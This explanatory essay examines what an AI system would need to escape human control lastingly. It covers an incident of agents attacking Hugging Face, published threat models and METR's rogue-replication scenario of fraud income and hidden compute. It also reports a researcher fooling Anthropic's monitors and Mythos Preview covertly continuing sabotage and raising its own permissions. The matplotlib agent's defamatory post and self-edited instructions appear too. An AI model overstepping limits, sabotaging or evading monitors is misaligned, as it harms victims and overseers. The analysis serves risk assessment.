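Higgins's argument about responsibility is stronger. OpenAI gave persistent agents impossible tasks and large budgets, and it missed early warnings. In preliminary experiments after the incident, it found that running agents with the instructions and software of its commercial coding product could reduce their tendency to attack systems outside the task by more than 99%. Clearer limits might therefore have prevented much of the harm. A developer can be responsible for putting an agent in a position to break a rule even if the agent understands the rule. The agents were "rogue" in the sense that they broke rules they understood, but the word is misleading if it suggests that they had become independent of OpenAI.

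Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, thinks the incident deserves more alarm. Writing in a personal capacity, she called it a major warning shot and possibly the last one. She felt that it was more than halfway to an AI takeover from the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier, when single agents edited tests or looked up answers. Another jump of the same size could lead agents to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company, and she expected them to be capable of this within about six months. They might then draw in newer models and gradually gain control of the company's work.

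The record supports much of this comparison. The attack involved hundreds of agents, projects that outlived individual runs, and at least one case in which a different model benefited from access that earlier agents had gained. OpenAI also calls the incident a "warning shot". But "halfway" has no agreed scale, and the next jump that Cotra describes would require a different motive as well as more skill. The agents were trying to pass a test, which gave them no obvious reason to keep going once it was over. Cotra acknowledges that they made little effort to deceive people, but argues that they easily could have done so if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of a scorer. That is plausible, since many of the same skills would be useful, but the incident didn't test it.

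## What lasting independence would require

The agents that attacked Hugging Face could no longer act once their runs on OpenAI's computers ended. To last, they would have needed a reason to continue after the test and other computers to run on. Several researchers have listed what an AI system would need to escape human control permanently, and their lists overlap considerably.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith published an influential early list of six steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He gave each step a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened.

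1. By 2070, people can affordably build systems that plan, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build and use such systems (80%).
3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
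4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and together cause over a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. This continues until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the six figures gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to over 10%.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three factors: the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment environment that provides the opportunity. An agent that manages cloud computers, for example, has chances to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, lists only two conditions, that the model attempts something harmful and that it succeeds.

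METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its findings. *Landmark new METR report*, a podcast episode from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, sorts them into motive, opportunity and means.

| | Capability | Propensity | Access | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | Seeks power in unintended ways | People deploy the system because it is useful | About 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 |
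| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Evades oversight, carries out long plans, blocks countermeasures | Uses these abilities to undermine control | Tools and permissions in an important setting | Early signs of the abilities, but too weak to cause loss of control |
| Anthropic | Succeeds despite monitoring and security | Attempts a harmful action | Already broad inside the company | Risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" |
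| METR | Can run agents without permission and protect them | Oversteps limits to finish hard tasks | Work inside AI companies | Could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but not hide a large one or make it withstand a determined shutdown |

These conclusions are compatible because they concern different outcomes. METR defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission, perhaps only for a short time. The *International AI Safety Report* considers systems outside anyone's control, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. A system might be able to start a rogue deployment but still be far from able to escape control in this lasting way.

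People could also lose control without any AI system gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption would cause this, just as a long power cut can make managers lose control of a hospital without putting anyone else in charge. The lists therefore cover only what an independent system would need, not all the ways AI could do serious harm.

### A goal that outlasts the task

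METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power. Anthropic reached a similar view of Mythos Preview. It thought that if the model ever tried to copy itself to an outside server, it would most likely be recklessly trying to get around an obstacle in a long, difficult task. The model might also start an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company to avoid a limit on its permissions.

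A motive of this kind disappears when the task ends, so an agent could have a good reason to start a rogue deployment but no reason to maintain it. Anthropic also looked for training tasks that might teach a more lasting interest in power, by having an early version of Mythos Preview rate each task out of 100. No rated task scored above 18, and staff checked by hand the few that the model failed to rate. This is mildly reassuring, though the model was judging its own training.

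A lasting goal has to be stored somewhere. If it is in the network's weights, every copy has it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Any copy of that network would have had the same flaw, but researchers could also have tested as many copies as they liked to find it.

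A goal can also persist in written notes, even if the model reading them would never have chosen it. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos Preview did not start sabotaging research on its own. When the testers gave it a record of sabotage already under way, it continued the sabotage at twice the rate of earlier models, usually covertly. One agent's notes might therefore keep a project going through many later sessions.

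Anthropic argues that if such a plan spread to hundreds of copies over a few days, a person would probably come across it. That seems likely, but someone would also have to act on the discovery. OpenAI's staff saw one of their agents' message boards in June and let the test continue.

### Planning and skill

Agents are best at work that is easy to check. METR found that agents could rewrite programs, find security flaws and speed up code in projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an opponent would do.

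Lasting independence depends heavily on these weaker skills, and an agent in hiding may learn of a mistake only when someone shuts it down.

A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic posing as a malicious Claude and trying to defeat the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's planning notes. METR found that the most advanced models still needed written reasoning for hard tasks, so a model planning the same attack would probably have revealed it in its reasoning. This protection would weaken if models learned to plan without writing, or to write misleadingly.

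Anthropic judged that running a hidden operation outside the company was near or beyond the limits of Mythos Preview's abilities. Both assessments concern models from early 2026. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

### Access: granted, found and taken

People grant an agent access when they give it an account, a tool or a budget. An agent finds access when it comes across something left exposed, such as a password in a public file. It takes access when it breaks in or tricks someone. Verma and Tkeshelashvili list examples from Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, including searching for login credentials, raising its own permissions and reaching resources that were deliberately off limits. In the Hugging Face attack, agents found exposed credentials and then exploited a flaw to take much more.

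Granted access is the easiest to end, because the operator knows about it and can withdraw it. Found access lasts until its owner notices the leak. Taken access can last even after someone fixes the original flaw, if the agent has used it to create new accounts.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how much freedom people give AI agents in ordinary use. It covers Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and agents that other organisations run on Claude models. Half of Claude Code's uninterrupted stretches of work last less than about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% lasted at least about 25 minutes in October 2025 and at least 45 minutes by January 2026. This increase was steady and did not jump with each new model, so it probably reflects users' growing trust as well as the models' growing ability.

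New users let Claude Code act without approving each step themselves in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped checking every step and to watch for problems instead. When Claude stopped by itself, 12% of the stops were requests for missing credentials or permissions.

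Anthropic sampled almost a million actions by the other organisations' agents. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000 actions, looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic often couldn't tell whether an action was real or part of a test.

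Most everyday access is therefore limited and easy to withdraw, but people grant more as an agent proves useful. Anthropic has since reported that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Inside Anthropic, Mythos Preview already had the opportunity to attempt most of the harmful actions in the company's risk assessment, so Anthropic could not rely on limited access to rule any of them out.

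### The matplotlib agent

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) recounts that Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code and that the agent responded with a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Shambaugh explains that the project requires human involvement in new contributions and had set this task aside for beginners.

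The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reproduces the operator's account, in which the agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, in an isolated environment with its own accounts. The operator reported telling it to find and fix bugs in scientific software, write a blog, and schedule its own reminders to look for work and answer comments. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* adds that the operator switched between several companies' models so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing.

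The operator gave little further guidance. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before the agent published it.

A text file named SOUL.md set out the agent's character. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down when the agent was right. According to SOUL.md, the agent's only memory between sessions was its files, which it was welcome to revise. The operator does not know when the line about not standing down appeared, so the agent may have added it, helping to write the standing instructions that shaped its later behaviour.

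Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. The post came during 59 hours of continuous activity, and the research and writing happened too fast for a person to have done them by hand. But nobody can verify the operator's story, and no full record of the agent's activity is public.

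Even if the agent did act without direction, the operator had supplied nearly everything it needed: a computer, accounts, a blog, paid access to models and a standing instruction to handle criticism on its own. So the agent didn't have to find or take any access. The operator also left it running for six days after the post. The agent became inactive on GitHub, where it had offered its code, after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down. It had a lot of autonomy in the ordinary sense, but it could not continue without its operator's support.

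### Computing power and money

A system that leaves its operator has to find another way to run. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024) describes a scenario in which someone steals or releases a model's weights, or the model copies them out itself. Agents running on the model then earn money, obtain more computing power, make more copies and hide from the authorities.

METR found no decisive barrier to lasting independence for sufficiently capable agents. Such agents could make money through business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals impersonate an executive or supplier to redirect payments. METR estimated that 5% of that market would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The agents could buy chips through shell companies or use ordinary gaming hardware, and run on many small, hidden clusters of computers.

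This analysis describes what competent agents might do, but current agents are not yet that competent. They can copy themselves between vulnerable servers, but in the tests described earlier they failed identity checks and lost money running real businesses.

The size of the best models is another obstacle. A standard server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of fast memory. If a model's weights took up five terabytes, one copy would need at least eight of these servers working together. A smaller model would be far easier to hide but less capable, so a system might have to give up some of the skill it needed to survive.

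An AI company would be paying for the computing power used by a rogue deployment inside it, but the deployment would have to share that computing power with people who want it. Anthropic points out that suitable chips are extremely valuable and that many of its staff could notice and investigate unexplained use, but it considers this only a weak safeguard.

### Electricity, chips and repair

An AI system that paid its own bills would still depend on people for almost everything physical. Its chips would need electricity and cooling, and someone would have to replace failed parts. New chips come from a few factories, which depend on specialised machines, materials and engineers from many countries.

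Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for AI systems that could sustain themselves and keep growing even if every human disappeared. They would need to run power stations, mines and chip factories, and to build and repair the robots that did the work. No existing system is close to this.

Independence from an operator requires much less. A fugitive can avoid the police for years while still buying food that other people grow. Similarly, a rogue system could rent computers from a company that didn't know who its customer was. But physical dependence would weaken its position over time. Its chips would wear out, and governments that knew about it could guard the supply of new ones more closely. It would also have a reason not to destroy the economy that kept it running, at least until it could do without people.

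### People who cannot or will not stop it

METR concluded that a company could shut down a rogue deployment, assuming that the company investigates and treats the problem as a high priority. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any point in the attack on Hugging Face, but it didn't yet know that they were responsible.

People may also notice a problem but hesitate to act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists energy grids, financial systems and cloud computing among the critical settings in which companies might use AI. If an agent ran part of a power grid, switching the agent off could cause the kind of damage its operators were trying to prevent. Competition could also push companies to remove safeguards that are slow or expensive. And as people grow attached to AI systems, some may want to free them from restrictions for ethical reasons.

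An open attempt to escape would probably make people more willing to act. Anthropic suggests that catching Mythos Preview trying to copy itself out might reduce risk by more than a successful escape would increase it, because the model could do relatively little harm if it got out. That argument will weaken as models become more capable.

### What human helpers could supply

Human helpers could meet several of these conditions for a system that could not meet them itself. A person can pass a bank's identity check, sign a lease, take delivery of a server and replace a broken part. Some helpers might not know they were working for an AI system, since it could hire them online through a company. Andon Labs' agents already employ people openly to do physical work.

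Others might help a system deliberately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that people could cause a loss of control by choosing to release highly agentic systems. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions malice and the belief that humans should have less control over AI as possible motives. A system might also persuade people to take its side. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments on the matplotlib dispute sided with the agent, mostly where people had read its version of events.

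A helper can supply money or hardware more easily than it can give a system a goal of its own. If the helper chooses the goal, the system is working for the helper, however much trouble it causes everyone else. The system would become independent only if it came to pursue a goal the helper would not endorse and could continue after the helper withdrew. A system with one helper is as easy to stop as MJ Rathbun was, but one with thousands of replaceable helpers could lose any one of them and carry on, as a large company does when an employee resigns.

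### How the conditions combine

The conditions fall into five groups: a lasting goal, enough planning ability and skill, access, continued computing power and money, and people failing to stop the system. Suppose that each has a 50% chance of being met. If they are independent, in the statistical sense that one tells us nothing about the others, the chance that all five hold is

0.5<sup>5</sup> = 0.03125, or about 3%

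But if they always hold or fail together, the chance is 50%. Two people could agree on the probability of each condition and still disagree about the total risk by a factor of 16.

The truth is probably somewhere in between, because some causes affect several conditions at once. Imagine a 50% chance that AI advances quickly, which would give each condition a 90% chance of being met, and a 50% chance that it advances slowly, which would give each a 10% chance. Each condition still has a 50% chance overall. The chance of all five is now

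0.5 × 0.9<sup>5</sup> + 0.5 × 0.1<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.295, or about 30%

Carlsmith's method allows for such links, since each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier steps have happened. But those conditions are hard to imagine properly. Estimating the chance that AI systems permanently disempower humanity means picturing a world where they have already done a trillion dollars of damage. The systems would have to be very capable to do that, which makes disempowerment more likely, but governments would also be alarmed, which makes it less likely.

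The two parts of Anthropic's assessment are linked in a similar way. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview probably has no hidden harmful goal, partly because the model is not good enough at keeping secrets to have concealed one during testing. It expects monitoring to catch most harmful attempts for much the same reason. If the model were better at secrecy than Anthropic believes, both conclusions would be weaker. For example, if there were a 10% chance of an attempt and a 10% chance that it would succeed, the risk would be 1%. But if the same hidden skill lay behind both, and an attempt would nearly always succeed, the risk would be close to 10%.

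Capability and access are also linked, because people give harder and more sensitive work to models that do it well. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date and also its riskiest. It compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. Verma and Tkeshelashvili object that clients can choose not to climb, while people who depend on AI are more like passengers on a plane with AI as its engine. Their objection strengthens the point about access, since an organisation that can't work without a model will find it hard to take away the model's access.

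All five conditions are necessary, so reliably blocking any one of them would prevent lasting independence, however closely the others are linked. But the block has to hold even when the other four are met. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning is least useful against a model that has learned to hide its plans, and such a model is also the most likely to get past the other safeguards. A physical limit on which computers can run the model works whether or not the model hides its plans, so it is more likely to hold when the monitor fails.
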